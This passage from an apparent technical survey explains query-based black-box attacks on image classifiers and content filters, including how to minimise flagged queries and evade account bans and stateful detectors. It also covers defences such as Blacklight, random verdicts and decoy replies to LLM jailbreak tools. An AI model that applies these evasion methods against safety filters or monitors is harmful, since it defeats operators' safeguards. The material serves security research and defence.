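Each cycle of the attack starts with the original image, which is flagged, and another image that passes. The attacker does a binary search along the line between them to find an image almost on the boundary, then tries a batch of small random changes to it. The attacker uses the results to estimate the direction that leads most directly away from the flagged region, and takes a step that way, halving the step until the new image passes. Because that image is clear of the boundary, another binary search can move it back toward the original, usually ending closer than the last search did.

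The estimate of the direction is

*v* = (1/*n*) × [φ(*x* + δ*u*₁)*u*₁ + φ(*x* + δ*u*₂)*u*₂ + … + φ(*x* + δ*u*ₙ)*u*ₙ]

where *x* is the image on the boundary, each *u* is a random direction of length 1, δ is the small size of the change, and φ is +1 if the changed image passes and −1 if the classifier flags it. The formula adds up the directions that pass, subtracts the ones that don't, and divides by the number of tests. It closely resembles the score-based formula, except that each test contributes only a plus or a minus where it used to contribute a slope.

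On the toy filter, a prober can start at any point on the boundary line and test four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first three raise the score, so the filter flags them. The last lowers it slightly and passes. The formula gives (−0.60, −0.25), which is within about 11 degrees of the best way out of the flagged region, (−0.6, −0.4). The error shrinks with more random tests. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a smooth boundary, the average estimate approaches the true direction as δ gets smaller.

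In practice δ can't be too small, because a halving search stops near the boundary, not on it, and test changes shorter than the remaining gap all pass and give no information. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the search precision and δ together, using a very precise halving search and setting δ to the current distance divided by the number of input values. They also subtract the average verdict from every verdict before adding up, which reduces the error when the tests fall unevenly on the two sides of the boundary.

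For an ImageNet photograph and Euclidean distance, the precision rule requires 26 queries for each binary search. The first batch of random queries used to estimate a direction has 100, and later batches grow with the square root of the round number, so the sixteenth has 400. Most queries therefore go into estimating directions, and Debenedetti and colleagues measured that share at 93%.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. After 1,000 queries, the median straight-line distance was 9.75 for HopSkipJump and 36.86 for the Boundary Attack. The medians were 2.30 and 31.95 after 5,000 queries, and 0.84 and 2.71 after 20,000. Forcing the network to give one particular wrong label was much harder: HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

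These counts are far below Nelson and colleagues' worst-case minimum for straight-line distance, which already exceeds a million queries with a hundred features. The experiments measure only how close an attacker gets on one trained network, whose boundary seems smooth enough that a few hundred local tests give a useful direction.

### Choosing only plus or minus

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) saved more queries under the largest-change measure. Once one value has moved by 8 levels, all the others can move by 8 levels without increasing the measured change, so the best disguise usually moves every value by the full amount. The attacker then only has to choose whether to raise or lower each value. That still leaves 2^150,528 combinations, but the attacker no longer needs to estimate a gradient.

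The attacker starts with a plus sign for every pixel value, which brightens the whole image, and finds how far the image must move in that direction before it passes. The attacker then flips the signs in a block of values and sends one query at the current best distance. If the classifier flags the image, the new pattern can't be an improvement in that test, and the attacker moves on to another block. If the image passes, a binary search finds how much closer the boundary is. The blocks start large and get smaller because neighbouring pixels tend to need the same sign.

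Chen and Gu allowed up to 10,000 queries per photograph and a change of at most 0.05 to each pixel value, about 13 levels out of 255. Against ResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 photographs with a median of 296 queries. HopSkipJump had a lower median, 183, but succeeded on only 19.9% of them. The medians count only successful attacks, so a weak attack that fails on every difficult image can have a lower median than a strong one.

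Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this trap by asking how many queries each attack needed before the median distance over 500 photographs reached a fixed target. For ResNet-50 they found:

| Attack | Target distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Straight-line, 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | Straight-line, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | Straight-line, 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
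| HopSkipJump | Straight-line, 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | Largest change, 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

OPT, by Cheng and colleagues, measures the distance to the boundary in many directions. Sign-OPT, a later version, only checks whether each new direction is better or worse. RayS and HopSkipJump can be compared only in the last two rows, where RayS used about a tenth as many queries as HopSkipJump.

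The Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries in Debenedetti and colleagues' test, far fewer than the 100,000 or more that they cite, mainly because a distance of 10 is easy to reach. Their figure also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' test, in which the attack was still at a median distance of 31.95 after 5,000 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues used better settings from later work, which may explain the gap. Published query counts can evidently change severalfold with the attack's settings and the choice of images.

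### The record since 2020

In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) limited their attack to 1,000 queries per image, noting that earlier papers typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000. They gained most of their efficiency by searching a smaller space of possible image changes. In one example, the attacker adjusts 972 numbers, which a fixed formula expands into a change to the whole image.

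*ADBA* (2024) avoids most of RayS's halving searches by testing two directions at the same distance, without measuring how far the decision boundary is along either. If only one fools the classifier, that direction is better, so two queries are enough to choose between them.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improved the starting point instead. They draw the first pattern of pluses and minuses from the statistics of the photograph, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, this pattern typically crossed the boundary at a largest change of 0.069, against 0.533 for RayS's all-plus start, so it began much closer to the required limit of 0.05. With up to 5,000 queries allowed, all three attacks succeeded on all 200 photographs, with a median of 263 queries for RayS, 102 for *ADBA* and 39 for their own method. Within 50 queries,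 their method had succeeded on 55% of the photographs and RayS on 16.5%.

They also attacked image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. At the same limit, the attack changed the label on 75% to 100% of the photographs, using a median of 21 to 23 queries. These services describe what is in a picture and don't block anything. Because they have so many labels, a small change to the image may be enough to replace one label with a similar one, so twenty queries is probably too low an estimate for a filter with only two verdicts.

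Attacks that must produce one chosen label have improved too, but they still need many queries. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, start from a picture of the desired category and blend it toward the original while preserving its edges. Their method needed 251 queries on average to remove 60% of the distance between the two pictures, against 845 for the next best method. The remaining 40% is still plainly visible, so other methods have to finish the attack. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, allowed pixel values to change by up to 0.2, or 51 levels, on ImageNet. Their attack succeeded on 17.1% of photographs within 500 queries and on 40.2% within 5,000. With 30 example pictures of the desired category instead of one, the success rate within 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%.

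Evading a filter that only passes or blocks inputs is closer to the easier task, since any passing input will do. If the filter flags only a small part of its traffic, the passing region is also very large.

Nearly all the low counts come from networks not trained to resist attack. Attacks succeed less often after adversarial training, which adds disguised images with their correct labels to the training data. Within 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on about half of the photographs against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, and on about a fifth of the images against one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Yuan and colleagues tried to force one chosen label on CIFAR-10 images and succeeded at most 5.7% of the time against two such defences.

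In Chen and Gu's tests, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.4% of pictures correctly in normal use. RayS, using only the network's verdicts and up to 40,000 queries per picture, reduced that to 54.0%, while the strongest attack with full access to the parameters reduced it to 50.6%. Concealing everything except the verdict therefore protected only about three more pictures in every hundred, although attacking each picture took much more work. On another network, the defence seemed to leave 70.4% accuracy under a strong full-access attack, but RayS reduced accuracy to 44.5%. The full-access attack had relied on a misleading gradient, which RayS does not use.

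### When a flagged query costs more than an ordinary one

All these counts treat queries as equal. For someone probing a real filter they aren't, since an ordinary upload attracts no attention and a flagged one may cost the attacker an account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose the formula

cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged

where *Q*_total is the number of all queries, including flagged ones, *Q*_flagged is the number of flagged queries, *c*₀ is the small cost of sending any query, and *c*_flagged is the extra cost when the filter flags it.

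They estimate the ratio between the two costs from the published rules of social networks. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and allowed 1,000 photographs in one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. They infer that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They acknowledge that this is an educated guess, because platforms reveal little about how they enforce their rules.

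The formula changes which search is best. On a line of 1,000 steps from a passing image to the forbidden original, binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. An attacker who instead starts at the passing end and advances one step at a time needs up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only one egg, so you have to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor.

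An attacker who can tolerate two flagged queries can advance about 32 steps at a time until the filter flags a query, then return to the last step that passed and continue one step at a time. If the boundary lies just after step 700, the first flagged query is the 22nd, at step 704. The attacker then tests 673, 674 and so on until the filter flags 701. This search takes 51 queries, and the worst case is about 63.

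Which method is cheapest depends on the cost ratio. The table applies the formula with an ordinary query costing 1 and uses the worst case for the last two searches:

| Extra cost of a flagged query | Binary search | Two-stage search | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 83 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 510 | 263 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 5,010 | 2,063 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,010 | 20,063 | 11,000 |

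The step-by-step search gets its whole result, about 10 bits by the counting argument, from a single flagged query, because the queries that pass also give information. Tests in random directions yield only about two bits per flagged query, because about half of them land on the flagged side. To lower that share, the attacker would already have to know which way the boundary faces.

This limits how far each attack can reduce its flagged queries. RayS uses 64% of its queries to measure distances, and Debenedetti and colleagues replaced its binary searches with step-by-step ones. They also stopped each search once the new distance was clearly shorter than the old one, which often avoided the flagged query. On ResNet-50, flagged queries fell by a factor of about 2.4, while ordinary queries rose by a factor of 3.4. A two-stage version reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.8 and used 8% fewer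 ordinary queries, so it beat the original RayS however heavily flagged queries are weighted relative to ordinary ones.

Reducing HopSkipJump's flagged queries was much harder. The best version cut them from 953 to about 611, a factor of 1.56, but raised ordinary queries from 799 to about 1.1 million. By the formula, this lowers the total cost only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 ordinary ones. That ratio is within the estimated range, but 1.1 million uploads for one picture would probably attract attention by themselves. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that such attacks on real security systems may not be worth the cost.

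### A commercial image detector

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a commercial service that detects adult images. It rates each picture from 1 (highly unlikely to contain adult content) to 5 (highly likely), and they counted a picture as flagged if it scored 4 or 5. They used 200 ImageNet photographs that a separate classifier had confidently marked as adult, to avoid assembling a new collection. Earlier tests on commercial systems had used only three to five images each, partly because the researchers had to pay for every query.

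The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median largest change of 32/255. The quieter version needed 311 queries to reach the same median, with 79 flagged. Changes of this size are noticeable and four times the limit in the laboratory test, but they did not alter what the pictures showed. Because the target is a median, about half of the pictures still needed larger changes.

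If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Meta did, the quieter attack would use up about 12 accounts per picture and the original about 25. Nobody tested these account estimates. The service sold its ratings to developers who expected to send it adult images, so it charged the same for every query and did not penalise users for flagged ones.

The detector was much harder to evade than the laboratory networks, which Debenedetti and colleagues attribute mainly to the image format. Laboratory attacks send images whose values can be any decimal number between 0 and 1. A real service accepts ordinary image files, in which each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, about 0.004. RayS normally measures distances to within 0.001, which is finer than these files allow. It makes progress by keeping each flip that brings the boundary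 closer, so it misses many improvements smaller than one level that would add up in the laboratory.

The same problem affects HopSkipJump even more. Under Chen and colleagues' rule for δ, a test at a straight-line distance of 10 changes a typical colour value by less than a millionth of its range. Rounding to 256 levels would wipe out nearly all of that change, and the few values that did cross a rounding point would each jump by a whole level. An attacker would have to use much coarser tests, which would give a less accurate direction. Debenedetti and colleagues did not separate the effect of the format from other possible causes, such as a better-trained detector, so the format's exact share of the difficulty is unknown.

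### From pixels to sentences

These query counts are hard to carry over to text filters. The image experiments stop when the change is small enough, which works because a picture with every value shifted by up to 8 levels looks the same to a viewer. In text, every edit replaces at least one visible character, and there is no standard measure of how much of a request's meaning has survived, so a figure like 1,752 queries to reach a distance of 10 has no counterpart for a question put to a chatbot.

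An attack on an image classifier succeeds once the disguised picture passes, but Cunningham and colleagues found that a disguised request that passes a chatbot's filter may still get a much worse answer. The image experiments also had unambiguous verdicts throughout, whereas a chatbot's refusal can come from the filter or from the model.

The attacks that need the fewest queries rely on properties of photographs. RayS works with large blocks because neighbouring pixels tend to need to change in the same direction, and Liu and colleagues' starting pattern comes from the frequencies that make up a natural image. An attacker on text couldn't use these properties, and so would lose the methods that cut the number of queries from thousands to dozens. But a person who rewords a request can use its meaning, which no pixel search does, and a wording that works may also work for other requests, whereas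 the image attacks start again with each picture. The image counts could therefore be too low or too high as a guide to the number of queries needed to evade a text filter.

The cost formula is easier to transfer to text requests than the quiet searches are, because the penalty for a flagged query depends on an operator's account rules, not on pixels. The quiet searches need many small steps between a harmless input and a forbidden one. With images, an attacker can create these steps by mixing two photographs in different proportions. With text, the attacker would have to write the steps by hand, and a filter might not score them in the intended order.

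## Experiments on limiting and detecting probes

A filter has to give verdicts, but its operator can limit how many each user gets. The simplest ways are to cap daily queries or close accounts with too many flagged queries.

### Limits and bans in numbers

A rate limit per account only slows down attackers who have few accounts. The RayS attack on a single photograph needed 328 queries, 244 of which were flagged. If a service accepts 50 queries a day from each account, an attacker with one account needs seven days. An attacker with seven accounts needs one day, because they can send each query from any account and still use all the earlier verdicts.

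Bans make attackers use up accounts. If the operator closes an account at its tenth flagged query, an attacker who makes 244 flagged queries needs 25 accounts.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can open a new account whenever one is banned, and that the operator can't link the accounts. An operator who recognised the same payment card could end the attack at the first ban. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't try to reduce the number of flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues' stealthier version of RayS cut that number by a factor of about 2.4, which would reduce the 25 accounts to 11. Finally, it assumes that flags never expire. If the count reset every night, an attacker could stop at nine flagged queries a day and finish in 28 days without losing an account.

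Operators have a good reason to let flags expire, since honest customers accumulate them too. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, an honest customer would collect ten flags after about 10,000 requests. That would take 500 days at 20 requests a day, but only ten days for a business sending 1,000 a day. With a nightly reset, the business would average one flag a day, and its chance of reaching ten in a day would be about one in nine million if flags occurred at random. Real false positives cluster by subject, though, so a virology teacher writing an exam might collect ten in an afternoon.

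### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Counting flagged queries does little to catch a search that stays mostly on the permitted side of the boundary. Stateful detection instead relies on the fact that boundary searches send long runs of nearly identical inputs. The operator turns each incoming query into a fingerprint, a short code that comes out almost the same for similar inputs, and compares it with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries. If the match is too close, the operator rejects the query or closes the account, regardless of whether the filter flagged the query.

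In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector that keeps a separate record of each account's queries. They trained a small neural network to turn every picture into 256 numbers, so that a picture and a rotated or brightened copy of it get similar numbers. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's record and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator bans the account and clears its record. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures, sent in random order, would trigger a ban.

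The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against two attacks that see only labels and try to force one chosen label. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but the attacker loses an account with each detection. The Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections, and NES, a label-only version of the random-nudge method, averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections.

Both results work out at one detection per 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can react at all, so it caught these attacks at almost the first opportunity every time, and in effect capped each account at 51 search queries. At that rate, an attack as short as RayS would lose only about six accounts, far fewer than under the ban after ten flagged queries. (Nobody ran RayS against this detector.)

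Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who know about the detector and disguise their queries to look less alike. The most successful of these attacks worked on 76% of pictures but still used up 97 accounts on average. The same attack used up only 12 when they replaced the neural network with a plain comparison of pixel values, so most of the protection came from the neural network's fingerprint.

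An attacker also learns from a ban that the last query was too similar to earlier ones. By their estimate, an attacker who picks queries well learns about 5.6 bits of information about the detector from each banned account. They suggest delaying bans until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, which limits this to about 4.4 bits. That is only a fifth less, and the delay could mean attackers need half as many accounts.

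An attacker with one account could also try to avoid detection by waiting. If the service deletes queries after 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker has to send 10,000 random pictures each time to push the earlier queries out of the record. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this raises the cost of one evading picture from about $20 to about $1,500. Storing the 100-hour record would cost the operator at most 14 cents a month per user.

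These defenses protect one picture at a time. The classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept any misclassified photograph could send unrelated ones and expect to find a mistake in about 13 tries. An attacker could similarly send a chatbot many different forbidden requests and keep whichever ones the filter misses. A similarity detector wouldn't catch this, but counting flagged queries would.

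### One record per account or one for everybody

An attacker can evade per-account query records by spreading similar queries over many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with all users' recent queries, and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning users.

Blacklight computes a picture's fingerprint without a neural network. It rounds the colour values to coarse steps, which removes tiny changes, and puts them in one long row. It then takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for large pictures) and applies a one-way hash, a function that turns data into a number and is practically impossible to reverse. A small CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 numbers, and Blacklight keeps the 50 largest as the fingerprint. A change to one value can affect only the runs that contain it, so two similar pictures share most of their 50 numbers. Blacklight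 rejects a query if it shares more than 25 numbers with any stored query. The operator also mixes a secret random value into the hash and replaces that value whenever the record of queries is wiped, for example once a day.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks against classifiers for four image collections. Blacklight detected every attack before it finished, usually within seven queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. False positives stayed below 0.1%. With Blacklight rejecting the queries it caught, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. (On the handwritten digits, most of the attacks rarely finished within that limit even without the defence, so the result means more for the other collections.)

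They also compared Blacklight with Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector on CIFAR-10, against attackers who simply carry on after each detection:

| Attack | Attack queries caught, record per account | Attack success | Attack queries caught, Blacklight | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 97% | 98.4% | 0% |
| NES with labels only | 1.3% | 85% | 98.4% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 82% | 68.8% | 0% |
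| ECO (scores) | 1.8% | 78% | 99.6% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The per-account record has low detection rates because the detector starts afresh after each detection, so it can catch at most one query in 51. Chen, Carlini and Wagner relied on the price of new accounts to stop attackers, while Li and colleagues assumed that attackers have as many accounts as they need. If an account cost $10, the Boundary Attack's 288 detections would cost an attacker $2,880 per picture, but they would cost nothing if accounts were free.

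Wrongly rejecting a query is also a milder mistake than wrongly closing an account. But a shared record can match queries from unrelated users. If two users upload the same popular picture on the same day, the pictures produce the same fingerprint, and Blacklight would reject the second upload. The tests used collections of distinct photographs, where this seldom happens.

Li and colleagues tested an attacker who waits for the daily reset after every rejection and then continues. The fastest attack, HopSkipJump, would have needed 1,092 resets, or about three years. The detector did worse against larger changes to the image, catching only 40% of HopSkipJump attacks at four times the usual limit. Loosening the matching rule didn't help and raised false positives to 0.74%.

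*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Feng and colleagues (2023) found defences of this kind insecure against attackers who adapt to them.

### Catching attackers without rejecting honest users

A detector that allows looser matches catches more attacks but also rejects more legitimate queries. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on how well any setting can balance the two.

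Their simplest case is a detector that rounds every input value to the nearest whole number and catches a query if all its rounded values match those of an earlier one. The attacker sends an input, then a copy with a small random change to every value. Let *F* be the false positive rate and *S* the chance that a change leaves all the rounded values the same, for an input that starts exactly on whole numbers. The detection rate *D* then satisfies

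*D* ≤ 1 − (1 − *S*)(1 − *F*).

Suppose there are ten values and the typical change is 0.25. Each value keeps its rounding about 95% of the time, so all ten do about 63% of the time. With 1% false positives the detector can catch at most 63% of such queries, and with 10% it can catch at most 67%. If the attacker doubles the size of the changes, the limit at 1% false positives falls to about 3%. (Hooda and colleagues print a different expression in place of 1 − *S*. It gives the chance that every value changes its rounding, when a single change is enough to escape. Their inequality is still true, but with ten values it allows detection rates of practically 100%.)

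Their general theorem covers any fingerprint that roughly preserves distances. The matching threshold can't be too wide, or honest queries would match each other. If *M* is the average distance between two honest queries and *F* is the false positive rate, the threshold can be at most about *M*/(1 − *F*), multiplied by a factor for how unevenly the fingerprint stretches distances. An attacker whose test changes are larger than this limit usually escapes detection. The limit is loose because, at a 0.1% false positive rate, it allows a threshold slightly wider than the average distance between honest queries, which would reject a large share of them.

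The theorem's false-positive rate applies to each pair of queries, so the chance of a false match also depends on how many queries are stored. If two unrelated queries match by chance one time in a million, an honest query has a 0.1% chance of a false match against 1,000 stored queries and a 63% chance against a million. An operator who keeps one record for all accounts therefore needs a much stricter fingerprint than one who keeps a separate record for each account.

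Hooda and colleagues tested the trade-off between detection and false positives on a million images, using Blacklight and PIHA, a later design that also keeps one query record for all users. Every gain in detection brought more false positives, and larger changes to the test images made the trade-off worse. But larger changes also give the attacker a poorer estimate of which direction to move in, so an attacker who spreads queries out to avoid detection has to send more of them or accept a worse search.

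### Later detectors

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose query provenance analysis, which judges a sequence of queries as a whole. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. An attack therefore forms a tree, with clusters of test changes around each step toward the target. Unrelated honest queries form small, scattered groups. The program adds up the similarities within each group and passes groups with unusually high totals to a small neural network that checks their shape.

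Across six attacks and four image collections, the new design caught 96% of attack queries with a 0.04% false positive rate. Blacklight caught 71% with a 0.77% false positive rate, and PIHA caught 77% with a rate of 0.17%. When attackers adapted, 4.08% of attacks succeeded against the new design, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the neural network on examples of each attack algorithm they then tested it on, so an unfamiliar attack might be harder to detect. Detection also took about 20 queries, compared with five for the older designs. The quickest attacks on commercial image-labelling services typically need about 20 queries, so about half of them would finish before the detector reacted.

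Results for the same defence also vary a lot between papers. Blacklight detected 94.9% of Boundary Attack queries on ImageNet in its creators' tests but 3% in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues. The earlier test required the attack to produce one particular label, so the attack started from a different picture and took longer, while the later test accepted any wrong label. This difference may explain much of the gap.

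In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) try to distinguish attackers from honest users whose queries are also similar, such as someone who uploads stills from a security camera. They use a loose matching rule to find runs of similar queries, then check how the classifier's scores change over each run. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores drift in one direction, while the scores of camera stills go up and down without a trend. An operator can run this check even if users see only verdicts, because the operator always has the scores.

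They hid 50 attack queries among 7,000 benign ones, including 2,000 camera stills. On ImageNet, averaged over five attacks, their method detected nearly all the attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of the benign ones (9% in the worst case). On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged none. Blacklight, at its default settings, wrongly flagged 42% of the benign queries on ImageNet and 31% on CIFAR-10. Tuning Blacklight eliminated these false positives but reduced the share of attack queries it detected to between 54% and 67%.

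A rate of 6% is still high when attacks are rare. In this test, it meant rejecting about 420 honest queries along with 50 attack queries, and the ratio would be worse for a service with a smaller share of attackers. But a real service might receive far fewer look-alike pictures, which would lower the rate.

Nearly all this evidence comes from images, and Li and colleagues left language for later work. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the equivalent for language models as a system that stores a user's past questions and answers and blocks the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. This system looks at what the user is trying to learn, so the questions don't have to resemble each other. But it has to attach the record to a stable account, and according to the benchmark's description, attackers may switch accounts.

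### Random verdicts

An operator can also make each answer less informative. Suppose the service reverses each verdict with probability *p*, independently every time. HopSkipJump adds up test directions with a plus or a minus depending on the verdict. On average, a test now contributes 1 − *p* parts of the right sign and *p* parts of the wrong one, so the useful signal shrinks to 1 − 2*p* of its old size, while the random scatter stays as large as before. Averaging *n* tests reduces scatter by the square root of *n*, so the attacker needs

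1/(1 − 2*p*)²

times as many tests to get an equally good direction. That is about 1.6 times as many at *p* = 0.1, four times at 0.25 and 25 times at 0.4. At 0.5 the verdict is a coin toss and no number of tests helps.

Similarly, an attacker can repeat a single query and take the majority answer. To keep the chance of a wrong majority below 1%, the attacker needs five repeats if each answer has a *p* = 0.1 chance of being wrong, and about 130 if *p* = 0.4. A ten-step binary search would therefore take 50 queries in the first case and about 1,300 in the second.

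Random reversals burden honest users much more than this. A filter that flags 0.1% of its traffic would refuse about 10% if it reversed one verdict in ten. It would also let through one in ten of the requests it should block, so an attacker could skip the search and resend the same forbidden request until it passed, which would take about ten tries on average. Random reversals are therefore close to useless for a safety filter unless the operator can confine them to queries that look like probes.

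*PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) detects probes of image classifiers and randomises the answers to them. A small second network uses the classifier's three highest scores to predict whether an input is a probe near the decision boundary. If so, the service returns the second most likely label half the time. After 30,000 queries on ImageNet, the median straight-line distance between the original image and the altered image found by the HopSkipJump attack was 8.4 with this defence and 1.0 without it. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.17 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 6.31 on ImageNet.

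The defense answers suspected probes at random, but the second network misses some probes. On CIFAR-10 it missed 2.4% of HopSkipJump's probes. If those misses were random, the formula would multiply the attacker's tests by about 1,700 rather than by infinity. For the Boundary Attack, with 8.8% missed, the factor would be about 130 under the same assumption. If a safety filter used this method, it would also let a forbidden request near the boundary pass about half the time.

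A service can make that kind of retrying useless by fixing its random choice for each input, for example by deriving it from a hash of the text. Repeating a request then returns the same verdict every time, so averaging the repeats gives the attacker no new information. This doesn't affect HopSkipJump, which sends a new input for every test. Each verdict still has an independent chance of being reversed, so the formula still applies. Honest users get consistent answers, but someone whose harmless question is refused because of a reversed verdict can't get past the refusal by repeating it. A forbidden request whose verdict is reversed passes every time, for everyone who sends it.

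Adding noise to scores harms honest users much less than adding noise to verdicts. A score-based attack compares two scores that differ very little, so a little noise can hide the difference, but it changes a verdict only if the score was already close to the threshold. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, calculate that noise with a typical size below 0.01 raises the number of queries an attack needs by many orders of magnitude with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

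Attackers can respond by making larger test changes, which produce larger differences in score. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) instead add noise to the incoming picture, and find that the protection depends on how large this noise is compared with the attacker's test changes. More noise also makes the classifier less accurate, so they train it further on noisy pictures. *Output Randomization* reports that when an attacker can calculate gradients directly, averaging a few samples is enough to overcome random outputs.

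Noise works well with stateful detection if attackers respond by repeating queries, because repeats are the easiest queries to detect. If attackers instead use larger test changes, they are harder to detect and less affected by the noise, but their searches are less accurate.

### Decoy answers

An attacker who sees a refusal knows to try again, so some recent defences instead return an answer that looks like a success but contains nothing useful. Li and colleagues considered misleading outputs for Blacklight but chose plain rejection, partly because convincing false answers take more computation and record-keeping.

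Language models make such answers easier to write, and the answers are more useful against automated attack tools, which send many prompts and use a second model to pick out replies that seem to comply. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that starts after the main model refuses a request. Another model then writes a harmless reply that seems to give the attacker what they asked for, working from a summary so that it never handles the full request. A third model checks whether the reply looks like a real breach and sends it back for improvement if it doesn't.

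They tested the decoys against four attack tools on six models. PAIR, which attacks with single prompts, succeeded on up to 90% of requests without decoys and at most 4% with them. The decoys were much less effective against X-Teaming, which attacks over a whole conversation. Its success rate against the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 95–100% to 53–80%, depending on the collection of requests.

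On GPT-4.1-mini, combining decoys with an output filter let through 2% or less of attacks by X-Teaming. The same combination let through 30% to 41% of attacks by another tool, DAGR, compared with 44% to 49% for the output filter alone.

GPT-4.1-mini also powered both the attackers and the evaluators in these experiments, so the decoys may have benefited from being judged by a model much like the one that approved them. Zhao and colleagues took the success rates from the attack tools' own reports, so the defence would look weaker than it was if a tool counted a decoy as a success.

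*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) explains the effect with a probability model. The attacker can send many prompts but can check only a few of the judge's picks by hand. Suppose the attacker sends 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of which would draw a harmful answer, and the filter stops 990 of those. The judge picks nine of the ten that get through, along with nine of the 9,000 harmless answers by mistake. Half of the picks are then real successes, and an attacker who checks ten picks at random finds at least one success 99.9% of the time.

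If the filter replaces the 990 stopped answers with decoys and half of them fool the judge, the judge picks out another 495 worthless replies. Only nine of its 513 picks are real successes, so checking ten of them finds one about 16% of the time. Sending more prompts doesn't help, because decoys and real successes increase in the same proportion, but checking 100 picks would find a real success about 83% of the time. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases in which the attacker can easily check every result, such as whether code runs.

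In their experiments, decoys lowered the estimated upper limit on attack success by up to two orders of magnitude and nearly eliminated verified successes by three attack tools. *HoneyTrap* (2026) proposes a related design in which one model uses long, vague and technical replies to keep the attacker believing that a breakthrough is near, while another monitors how well this works.

Decoys can be worse than refusals for an honest user. Someone who is refused knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a pharmacist whose harmless question set off the filter would get a confident answer written to be useless. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service with a million requests a day would send about 1,000 such answers daily. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they measured it with IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. It was not designed to measure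 how wrongly refusing harmless questions affects the people who ask them.

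## What refusals, error codes and timing reveal

Some operators answer suspected attackers with decoys or random verdicts, but most services simply refuse. A refusal often comes with an error code, a stated reason or a noticeable delay. In 2002 a cryptographer worked out how much an attacker can do with one of these signals.

### The padding oracle

In computer security, an oracle is a system that an attacker can query to learn something hidden. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that a server becomes an oracle just by reporting that a message is badly formatted, and that an attacker can use those reports to decrypt other people's messages.

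The encryption works on blocks of eight bytes, where a byte is a number from 0 to 255. Few messages fill their last block exactly, so the sender pads it. If three bytes are missing, the sender adds three 3s, and if one is missing, a single 1. The receiving server decrypts the message and checks that it ends in 1, or 2 2, or 3 3 3, and so on. If it doesn't, the server typically returns an error.

To decrypt a block, the server runs the cipher backwards with the secret key and gets eight intermediate bytes. It then combines these with the previous encrypted block using XOR, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The attacker doesn't know the intermediate bytes but can choose the previous block by putting a made-up block in front of an intercepted one and sending the pair to the server.

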